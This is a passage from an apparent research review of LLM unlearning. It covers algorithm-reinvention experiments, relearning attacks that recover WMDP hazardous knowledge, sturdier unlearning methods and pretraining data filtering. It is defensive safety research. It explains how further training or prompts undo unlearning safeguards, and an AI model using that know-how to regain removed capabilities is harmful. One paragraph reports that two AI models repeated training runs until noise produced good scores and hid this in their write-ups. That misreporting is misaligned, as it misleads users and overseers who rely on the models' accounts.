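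### Twenty algorithms, removed one at a time

Zhao and colleagues built on this proposal and ran the most direct test of recomposition so far. They unlearned 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, in each of three open models: the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. They did not try to remove everything that leads to an algorithm, so the models still knew related algorithms, as they would after a developer's unlearning.

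The training had two stages. The researchers first needed examples of how each model would answer if it had never learned the algorithm. They took questions about the algorithm, replaced its name with a random string, recorded the model's answers and then put the name back. Training on about 3,000 of these examples made the model respond as if the name were unfamiliar.

In the second stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm. Another language model judged each answer and gave it a reward:

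r = 1 if the answer reveals nothing about the algorithm and is readable, and r = 0 otherwise.

Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their question. The researchers began each answer with a statement that the model remembered the algorithm, to keep it from merely learning to open with a refusal. They used ordinary programming and mathematics examples as the retain set.

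Zhao and colleagues then asked about 50 new questions per algorithm. On average, 96 percent of the answers from Qwen Thinking showed no knowledge of the target, as did 94 percent from Qwen Instruct and 90 percent from Gemma.

In the test for reinvention, each unlearned model received a programming problem with a time limit that ruled out the common slower methods. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds to find a solution. After each failed submission, a copy of the same model explained what was wrong. Each problem had eight versions, and there were 128 attempts at each of three hint levels. The first level had no hint, the second gave the general idea, and the third described the procedure step by step.

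The researchers also read every program that passed the tests. They did not count one Gemma program that found the most common item in a list by sampling 64 positions, because this method could fail on other lists.

The table shows the share of the 20 algorithms that each model produced at least once, with the average success rate per attempt in brackets.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
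|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Thinking | 95% (81%) | 50% (30%) | 65% (39%) | 100% (73%) |
| Qwen Instruct | 85% (38%) | 30% (7%) | 45% (13%) | 80% (47%) |
| Gemma | 100% (80%) | 55% (35%) | 70% (41%) | 100% (73%) |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints. With step-by-step hints, the models recovered most of the nine, so they could still write those programs. This is little evidence about whether they can reinvent an algorithm, because a step-by-step hint supplies knowledge from outside the model.

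### An algorithm the models found

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point, provided no link has a negative length. It keeps a provisional distance for each point. At each step it takes the nearest unfinished point, fixes that point's distance, and checks whether going through it shortens the route to each of its neighbours. Fixing the distance is safe because a detour through points that are farther away can't be shorter.

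Zhao and colleagues used a sample problem with five points. A link of length 10 joins point 1 to point 2, and a link of length 5 joins it to point 3. Point 3 is nearer, so the algorithm fixes its distance from point 1 at 5. A link of length 2 from point 3 to point 2 then cuts the distance to point 2 from 10 to 7, and another link gives point 5 a distance of 14. Point 2 is now the nearest point whose distance isn't yet fixed, and a link of length 1 from there gives point 4 a distance of 8.

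After unlearning, Qwen Thinking solved this type of problem in 55.5 percent of attempts without hints. In one successful attempt, it considered two related algorithms that it had retained and rejected both as too slow. Its first submission wrongly treated every link as having the same length. Its second used one of the slow algorithms and ran out of time. It then reasoned that it could meet the time limit by scanning all the unprocessed points after each step to find the nearest one, and the resulting program passed.

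In one failed attempt, the model came close to the same idea. It considered processing points in order of their current distance, but attributed this to Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem, and dropped the idea. After 20 rounds it was still submitting the slow algorithm.

Dijkstra's algorithm is weak evidence of recomposition, however, because it had the lowest forgetting rate of the 20 on all three models. On Gemma, about a quarter of the test answers still revealed it. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, is better evidence. None of Qwen Thinking's test answers revealed anything about it, yet the model solved 96.1 percent of the problems. Familiar patterns of code may still have survived, because the unlearning questions were about concepts and deliberately excluded the programming tasks.

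### An algorithm they did not find

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two square grids of numbers, called matrices. The obvious method splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies pairs of blocks, which takes eight multiplications. Strassen found a way to use seven. Both methods split the blocks again in the same way until only single numbers are left. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this takes ten rounds, so the obvious method uses 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, multiplications and Strassen's uses 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

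If A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂ are the blocks of the first matrix and B₁₁ to B₂₂ those of the second, four of the seven products are

M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)

M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)

M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂).

The top-left block of the answer should be A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁, and it equals M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇. The second expression expands to twelve terms, ten of which cancel. The saving comes from reusing some of the same products in the other blocks.

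The method uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which every model kept. In ROP terms, the models had all the gadgets but lacked the plan. No single step looks like progress until all the cancellations work, so a model can't easily improve a partial solution. No model found the method without hints or with the general hint to use fewer than eight multiplications. When the step-by-step hint listed all seven products, Gemma succeeded in 88.3 percent of attempts and Qwen Thinking in 25 percent, while Qwen Instruct still failed every time.

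Only Gemma's result shows an effect of unlearning, because the two Qwen models could not solve the problem without hints even before unlearning. The next table gives success rates without hints for five of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Qwen Thinking, before | Qwen Thinking, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | 100% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Dijkstra | 100% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 88.3% |
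| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (text search) | 100% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Moore's majority vote | 96.1% | 0% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Strassen | 0% | 0% | 60.9% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues compared recovery with difficulty ratings from Luogu, a website for competitive programmers. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 out of 8, and no model recovered any of the six rated 4 to 7.

Moore's majority vote is the exception among the easy algorithms. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list while storing only one candidate and one counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and at zero the next item becomes the candidate. The program takes a few lines, but the idea that unequal items can cancel each other out is hard to reach by small improvements. Difficulty ratings mostly reflect how hard it is to apply a known method.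 Like the length of a piece of removed knowledge, they are a poor guide to how easily a model could rebuild it.

### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as approximate upper bounds on what the models could have invented. They reason that leftover knowledge can only help, so a model that had never seen the algorithms would do no better.

That does not follow, because the training discouraged reasoning towards the target as well as removing knowledge. The judging model was told to count an answer as revealing the algorithm if it correctly stated the core steps, even when "presented as a fresh derivation". A model that worked out Dijkstra's method from scratch during training therefore earned no reward. This may have taught the models to avoid ideas they could otherwise have reached, in which case the recovery rates are too low.

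The training also somewhat weakened the models' general abilities. Averaged over the 20 unlearned versions, Qwen Thinking's score on a mathematics competition fell from 81.3 to 77.1 percent, and Gemma's from 82.2 to 68.0 percent. The Gemma version that had unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method used in data compression, scored only 45.6 percent. Its failure to reinvent that method may be partly due to a loss of reasoning ability. Each unlearning run happened only once, so chance could also explain some of the differences between algorithms.

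The researchers' main evidence against serious damage is that the models recovered when given hints. This shows that they could still write and debug programs for these problems, but inventing an algorithm requires a kind of search that following a description doesn't. Removing knowledge also can't by itself explain some of the results, such as Gemma doing much better on Dijkstra's problem after unlearning than before.

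The problem statement also helped the models by revealing that an algorithm with a certain speed existed, which the original inventors did not know. In the successful attempt on Dijkstra's problem, the model worked backwards from that speed. For Strassen's problem, the required speed was written as n to the power log₂ 7, which makes the number of multiplications almost obvious. An experiment on recomposition has to state the goal, but supplying the speed gives slightly more help than that, as does supplying tests that showed the models immediately whether each attempt had worked.

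More feedback did not help the models recover more algorithms. Qwen Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of attempts with no explanation of its errors, 30.1 percent with explanations from a copy of itself, and 36.6 percent with explanations from a much stronger model, but it recovered exactly half of the algorithms in all three cases. Without explanations, its answers became shorter from round to round and sometimes attributed its failures to the tests, a pattern that Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". New attempts were more useful than long ones, probably because a model that starts with a wrong approach tends to refine it.

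### What hiding the names measured

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names but did not change the models' parameters. They collected the names each model used while solving a problem, including misspellings and the names of other algorithms, and blocked the tokens that began those names. They blocked 42 tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm on Qwen Thinking. The test covered Qwen Thinking, Gemma 12B and two larger models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

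The 19 to 39 percent drop in recovery in the paper's summary is the relative fall in each model's average success rate. Gemma 12B's rate, for instance, fell from 80.3 to 48.9 percent, a drop of 31.4 percentage points or 39 percent of the original rate. The average fall across the four models was 23.2 percentage points.

Of the 80 combinations of model and algorithm, the number with at least one success fell only from 79 to 74 after the removal. The two larger models still succeeded at least once on every algorithm, and their success rates fell by 19 and 21 percent, compared with 28 and 39 percent for the smaller ones.

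Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models rely too much on memory, with the name prompting them to recall the method. That is plausible for hard algorithms. After losing the name of the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting the links with the lowest total weight, Qwen Thinking submitted a simpler calculation that gave the wrong answer. But the blocked tokens also included single letters and parts of ordinary words. Blocking them lowered scores by an average of 3.7 points on general programming tests and 6.0 points on mathematics tests, so memory of the algorithm does not explain the whole drop.

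This test can't measure reinvention because all the knowledge was still in the parameters, but it does show that a model can fail at a problem because it has lost a convenient way to access knowledge it still has. The failures after unlearning could have the same cause, and neither the forgetting questions nor the programming tests would reveal it.

### Stronger models and open problems

Zhao and colleagues unlearned algorithms only in models that are small by 2026 standards, and they leave larger ones to future work. Evidence about stronger models comes from open problems in mathematics, whose answers don't have to be removed because no one has written them down.

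A general-purpose reasoning model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* says that the company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search for proofs. This matters for unlearning because developers want to keep a model's general reasoning when they remove dangerous knowledge.

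In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in all dimensions. The key was an auxiliary equation that the model constructed, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version checked by Lean the next day.

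The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic puzzles. 杨 notes that hundreds of papers had started from the hypothesis. The model therefore proved something that most of the literature assumed to be false, and Lean checked that proof too.

These successes are a selection from many attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an earlier OpenAI release, from 6 October, in which a model worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of those results as full solutions and 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and others had needed repairs.

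Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive subscription, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of each at $100 to $1,000. A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on one problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The cost of deriving something new can evidently fall quickly, although the problems differ in difficulty.

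The fluid-flow result also raised the question of who had supplied the plan. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been doing closely related research, publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his and a colleague's work. A hint can be less specific than that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, listed ten problems on which an unreleased model had made progress. In ordinary chat sessions, two other models then proved one of the same results, that the algebraic objects called nonsofic groups exist. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that the obstacle is often just knowing which question to ask.

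This is bad news for unlearning in formal subjects. Someone has already found any knowledge that is removed, so a user may know that the goal is reachable and be able to state it precisely. Rediscovery should then be easier than solving a comparable open problem. The comparison is still indirect, since nothing had been removed from OpenAI's models and they could draw on the whole literature around each problem. Nobody appears to have unlearned an algorithm from a model of this strength and then asked the model to reinvent it.

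### Rediscovering a training method

Machine learning research is a harder case, because reasoning alone doesn't show whether a new training method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes close to testing reinvention, but without unlearning. The test uses a method published too recently for two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have learned about it.

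The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked each of the two models to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one, without describing SDPO to them. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised processors and no internet access.

Neither model found SDPO or anything as good. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for this, the part that counted towards the task achieved 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

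Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their write-ups mentioned this barely or not at all. It took a specialist's review to find that the methods did very little. A user without that expertise would have received a confident description of a method that did not work, and might not have discovered the problem in a field where testing is slow or dangerous.

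Owen and Bye also report on two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments. Knowledge of the method was therefore only part of what the task required. If a model has learned a method but struggles to use it, unlearning the method removes less ability than a test of factual knowledge suggests, but the method is also harder to rebuild.

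An earlier study, described in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), found something similar. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 1 and 2 points out of 6. The agents fell short partly because they didn't abandon unpromising directions and responded uncreatively when the research design ran into trouble.

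These samples are small, covering one training method and two research questions. Models also do better when experiments are quick. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the task was to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and each solution was quick enough for the testers to run 200 times. Fable introduced new ideas, while two earlier models mostly shortened the existing training schedule.

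### Reasoning, testing and measurement

Dividing facts into systematic and arbitrary is too coarse to explain these results. Strassen's algorithm is as systematic as Kadane's, since both follow from arithmetic, but the small models found only one of them. When knowledge can be deduced, the obstacle is the search, and stronger models are better at searching. Removing an algorithm might therefore be safe in a 2024 model but not in a 2026 model that had lost exactly the same information. The protection from unlearning in formal subjects is likely to weaken with each generation of models, even if the removal is perfect.

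Better reasoning helps less when a method depends on experiments. A model has to choose which experiments to run, interpret noisy results and notice when an approach has failed. Two leading models did this badly in the Epoch AI test, even though they could run every experiment themselves. For a laboratory procedure, the model would also need a person to run the experiments.

Software lies between the two, because a computer can test a guess in seconds at almost no cost. Models have rebuilt or discovered the most when they could test guesses this way, so developers have less reason to rely on unlearning for dangerous programming techniques than for techniques that have to be worked out in a laboratory.

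## Tests of models unlearned on hazardous topics

The reinvention experiments removed harmless algorithms. Tests on hazardous topics mostly use WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers designed most of these tests to find knowledge that unlearning failed to remove, so the results are only indirect evidence about recomposition.

### Low scores and side effects

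The tests usually have two stages. In the first, researchers check that the model's WMDP score has fallen to about 25 percent, the level of random guessing, and that its general ability has not fallen. Many studies, including *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the second stage, researchers train the model further or change the conditions in some other way, then measure its WMDP score again.

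A model can pass the first stage without losing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its parameters unchanged, so everything the model had learned is still there. On the open model Zephyr 7B, the method still lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and the MMLU score only from 58.9 to 58.1, results that suggest almost perfect unlearning.

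An average over all of MMLU can also hide damage to subjects close to the removed topic. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, therefore scored those subjects separately. They measured each loss as a share of the original accuracy:

relative drop = 100 × (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU lowered scores by 48.4 percent on the hazardous questions and by 27.9 percent on the neighbouring subjects of virology, college biology and computer security. Three of the 12 methods tested barely changed either score. Four others, including gradient ascent, lowered the hazardous score to chance but did at least as much damage to the neighbouring subjects, and also harmed general ability.

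Results also vary between models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combined forgetting and general ability into one score, which is zero if MMLU falls to chance. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral 7B but hardly changed it on three other models of similar size. Their own method did better than RMU on three of the four models, but it scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B, which means the model lost its general knowledge too.

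### Training on some facts and testing others

If researchers train an unlearned model on hazardous text and its score rises, the training may simply have taught it the answers. In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing removed facts that do not reveal one another and dividing them into two groups. They trained the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other.

The researchers cut WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill instead of a fact. They divided the remaining questions into five equal parts, unlearned all five, then trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They did the same with the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and invented birthdays. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers.

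Their main measure compares the unlearned model with the original after identical training:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T / original model's accuracy on V after training on T.

For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent. In one test with RMU, the event dates came back even after unlearning had reduced that accuracy to 25 percent. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why the methods failed.

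### Why a quick return indicates leftover knowledge

T contains none of the answers to V, so training on it cannot have supplied them. Recomposition is also implausible, at least for the event dates, which are as hard to infer as the World Health Organization's founding date. The answers must therefore have remained in the parameters, and training on T made them accessible again.

How quickly a model regains its score would be weak evidence by itself. Deeb and Roger point out that earlier tests measured how much training this took, but had no reliable baseline for how much would indicate that the knowledge had been removed. Their argument depends on the facts being independent.

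Two experiments with the invented birthdays tested the design. In the first, a model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on V after training on T, not far above chance, so the training taught it little about V. The second used a model that certainly still held the removed birthdays, because they were stored in the first half of its layers and unlearning was applied only to the second half. Unlearning cut its accuracy to 35 percent, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, although it might miss facts that are hidden separately in different parts of a model.

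Deeb and Roger recovered the removed information when using an early version of the birthday data, which contained a few duplicate names. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. A small overlap between facts can thus easily distort such a test. The result also suggests that facts a model learned shortly before unlearning are easier to remove than facts from its original training. Wu and colleagues' experiments on invented families may therefore make removal look easier than it is for real knowledge.

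The argument is weaker for WMDP than for event dates, because a model might infer some of the hazardous answers from general biology knowledge, which unlearning can damage and further training can repair. Deeb and Roger's control, in which the model was never taught the facts, covered only the birthdays, so it does not show how much of the WMDP recovery came from such inference.

They also designed the test to exclude recomposition as far as possible. They removed the skill questions, where reasoning from retained knowledge would probably help most, and they note that the method does not suit abilities such as coding. The recovery rate is therefore not evidence for or against the ROP prediction.

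Other adversarial evaluations from 2024 and 2025 likewise found that unlearned models still held much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

### Sturdier unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since tried to make unlearning last. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model to relearn the hazardous material, then use the copy to work out how to change the main model. They block any parameter change that would harm performance on retained text. By their measure, their method, MUDMAN, is 40 percent better than a simplified version of TAR, an earlier method that also prepares for relearning.

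The largest model in these experiments had only a billion parameters. In the WMDP experiments, Sondej and colleagues allowed MMLU scores to fall by at most one percentage point, but they left out the benchmark's questions on biology and health, the subjects most at risk when a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge. They also acknowledge that they would need a test like Deeb and Roger's to tell whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

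*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, September 2025) compared six established methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Either much of the knowledge remained recoverable or the model's general ability collapsed. With one version of NPO, much of the knowledge was recoverable at first, but general ability collapsed as unlearning continued. RMU was less likely to cause collapse but left more knowledge recoverable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to methods that penalise every word in the forget set, including common ones such as "get" and "do".

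Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer a related explanation of why knowledge returns. When they unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the same changes had 84 percent as strong an effect on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The unlearning had mostly damaged patterns that many facts share. Further training on other facts repairs those patterns, which makes the removed fact accessible again.

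Their method, CIR, filters out the shared patterns before changing the model, so it mainly alters what is specific to the target. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's division of facts. The drop in accuracy that remained after further training was 80 times as large with CIR as with the better of two older methods on the biology questions, and 30 times as large on the cybersecurity questions. These multiples are so large partly because the older methods produced almost no lasting drop. CIR also damaged the model much less. The researchers stopped it when the model's error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent, but allowed the older methods a rise of 3 percent.

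*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a further step, minor component unlearning (MCU). It directs unlearning away from the strongest patterns in the model's activations, because further training restores those most easily. The table shows the results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.1 percent on MMLU before unlearning.

| Removed knowledge | Method | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After further training on other removed facts | MMLU after unlearning |
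|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| WMDP biology | CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| WMDP biology | CIR and MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | CIR | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | CIR and MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Event dates | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
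| Event dates | CIR and MCU | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

In biology, the RMU model regained 62 percent of the accuracy it had lost, but the model treated with CIR and MCU regained only 9 percent. The event dates are the clearest evidence that less knowledge remained, because a model can hardly infer them. General ability also fell only slightly, by about one point on MMLU.

Scale is the main obstacle. Sondej and Yang evaluated CIR on only 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and they expect that protecting a whole field would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would first have to write those facts down, and publishing the list would be a security risk.

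CIR, like any method that spares benign knowledge, also leaves the model with more material that it might use to rebuild what was removed. Neither group tested whether a model could do this.

### How far to trust the sturdier results

Making a model resist relearning can reduce its general performance much more than Xiao and colleagues found. *SAUL* (2026) compares methods on Zephyr 7B after adjusting each one to bring the model's WMDP score close to chance. The model scored 41.4 percent on MMLU with a method built to resist relearning, against 54.2 percent with SAUL, the paper's own method.

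A model can also seem to resist relearning because its general ability is badly damaged. When Ataee and Triantafillou trained their unlearned models further, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points on the hazardous questions, while three versions with severe general damage regained about one point or less. A low score after further training is therefore evidence of resistance to relearning only if the model's general ability is intact.

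The result also depends on the training settings. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried a range of settings on methods that included TAR and other sturdier designs. Under some settings, models treated with these methods returned to about 60 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers also studied defences that aim only to increase the amount of further training a model needs to regain its knowledge. They proved that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of these defences with effort proportional to the model's size.

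*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reported a partial improvement. After further training, a model unlearned with NPO alone scored 63 percent on the biology questions, while one that also had the paper's protection scored 36 percent. Because the training examples came from the forget set, the test does not show whether these scores reflect knowledge that survived unlearning or knowledge that the training put back.

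### What a regained score leaves open

Even training on facts separate from those being tested can raise a model's score without uncovering hidden knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used questions about invented authors that were written after the model's release, so it could not have known the answers. After training on questions about some of the authors, the model did significantly better on questions about the others, presumably because it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

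WMDP has similar weaknesses. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose after further training, but in only 14 percent of the rest. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be better guessing.

Scores also depend on the answer format. In one test by Feng and colleagues, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 percent of the biology questions but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3 percent. Recognising an answer among four options is much easier than producing it. Neither ability shows that a model could guide someone through a practical task. A low score also doesn't rule out recomposition, because WMDP tests components only separately.

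### A model that never had the knowledge

To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same test on a second model that never learned the hazardous topic but is otherwise as similar as possible. What this model gets right before any further training must come from inference or guessing. Any rise in its score afterwards must come from the training. The unlearned model's advantage over it is then an estimate of leftover knowledge:

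leftover knowledge ≈ unlearned model's score after training − never-taught model's score after the same training.

The estimate is reliable only if the two models have similar general ability. Unlearning can damage a model's reasoning, which would lower the first score and hide some of the leftover knowledge.

*UNO* (2025) applies this comparison to image generators and finds opposite results on two datasets. With celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more of the removed images than a model retrained without them, which suggests leftover knowledge. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less than the retrained one. These models also failed to match a retrained model, because they had become worse at learning the digits than a model that had never seen them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for extending the comparison to a model's internal activations, because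 outputs alone can make unlearning look more successful than it is.

Testing for recomposition requires a different task that takes several steps of reasoning. Researchers would have to give it to a model that was never taught the topic and judge the answer it produces, rather than its choice among listed options. If the model succeeded, it could not have done so from memory.

Few tests compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the removed topic, because the second model has to be trained from scratch on filtered data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes this comparison and treats the models trained on filtered data as the "gold standard" for how slowly an unlearned model should relearn. Its experiments remove languages and arithmetic operations, which are much easier to filter out of training data than a hazardous part of biology.

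## Models that never saw the topic

Models trained on filtered data are a control missing from most tests of unlearned models. They have little or no leftover knowledge of the topic, so what they can answer about it must come mostly from recomposition, later training or the prompt.

A filtered model may still have seen some of the topic, because filters miss material, and a model can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Missed material therefore makes recomposition look easier than it is. Filters also remove harmless text, including related knowledge that a model might have used to rebuild the topic, which makes recomposition look harder than it is.

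### Filtering hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed only in how their training text was filtered, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

The full filter has two stages. The first selects documents that contain at least two technical terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, compiled from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The second is a small classifier that labels each selected document as hazardous or not. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

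A strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two listed terms, which removed about 8 percent of documents in the main training phase and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. A weak version used the classifier in the final phase only and removed about 5 percent there. Both versions discarded plenty of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology filter catches 98 percent of its targets with a precision of 44 percent, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

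A model can get 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the test to correct for such shortcuts. In the first, they removed the questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. In the second, they measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the other options, so it could not compare them. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both versions. The table gives the results in percent.

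| Training data | WMDP biology, options together | WMDP biology, options apart | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were presented separately, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were presented together. Some of that surplus may come from documents the filter missed. Some may be a modest form of recomposition, in which the model uses general biology to rule out wrong answers.

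A failed experiment suggests that some of it may not be knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then trained the filtered models on the result, hoping to lower their scores further. The scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A small rise on WMDP is therefore poor evidence that a model has regained or rebuilt anything.

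### What further training brought back

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, because its developer has published the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models withstand further training, and compared them with an unfiltered model treated by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, which resembles RMU, retrains a model to change the direction of its activations on hazardous text while leaving its activations on ordinary text alone.

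They first trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model soon regained its score on the hazardous questions, but the filtered models did not improve. Since the articles were not about the hazardous topic, the regained score must have come mostly from knowledge left in the model. The filtered models had no such knowledge to recover, and the extra general training did not help them infer the answers.

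The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Circuit breaking again failed early. The filtered models learned from the papers but still trailed the unfiltered model at the end.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They think finding suitable text would be harder, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. An attacker would need more dangerous text than those papers, which Li and colleagues chose to be fairly harmless.

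### Putting the answer in the prompt

The same models provide the main test of whether a model can use missing knowledge supplied from outside. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the forget set. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The model saw only the question in the closed-book test and also saw the abstract in the open-book test.

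The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer from memory. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by one of the groups behind the work, reports that they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given reference text to read. A small gap remained, perhaps because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it has already learned.

This supports the argument by Shumailov and colleagues that a prompt can restore a topic even after perfect removal. Filtering removed facts about the topic but left general skills that also work on text about it. However, the test was lenient because every abstract contained the answer, so the model only had to find it. EleutherAI compares the set-up to a search tool that always returns the right page. Finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than using a supplied fact in a long plan.

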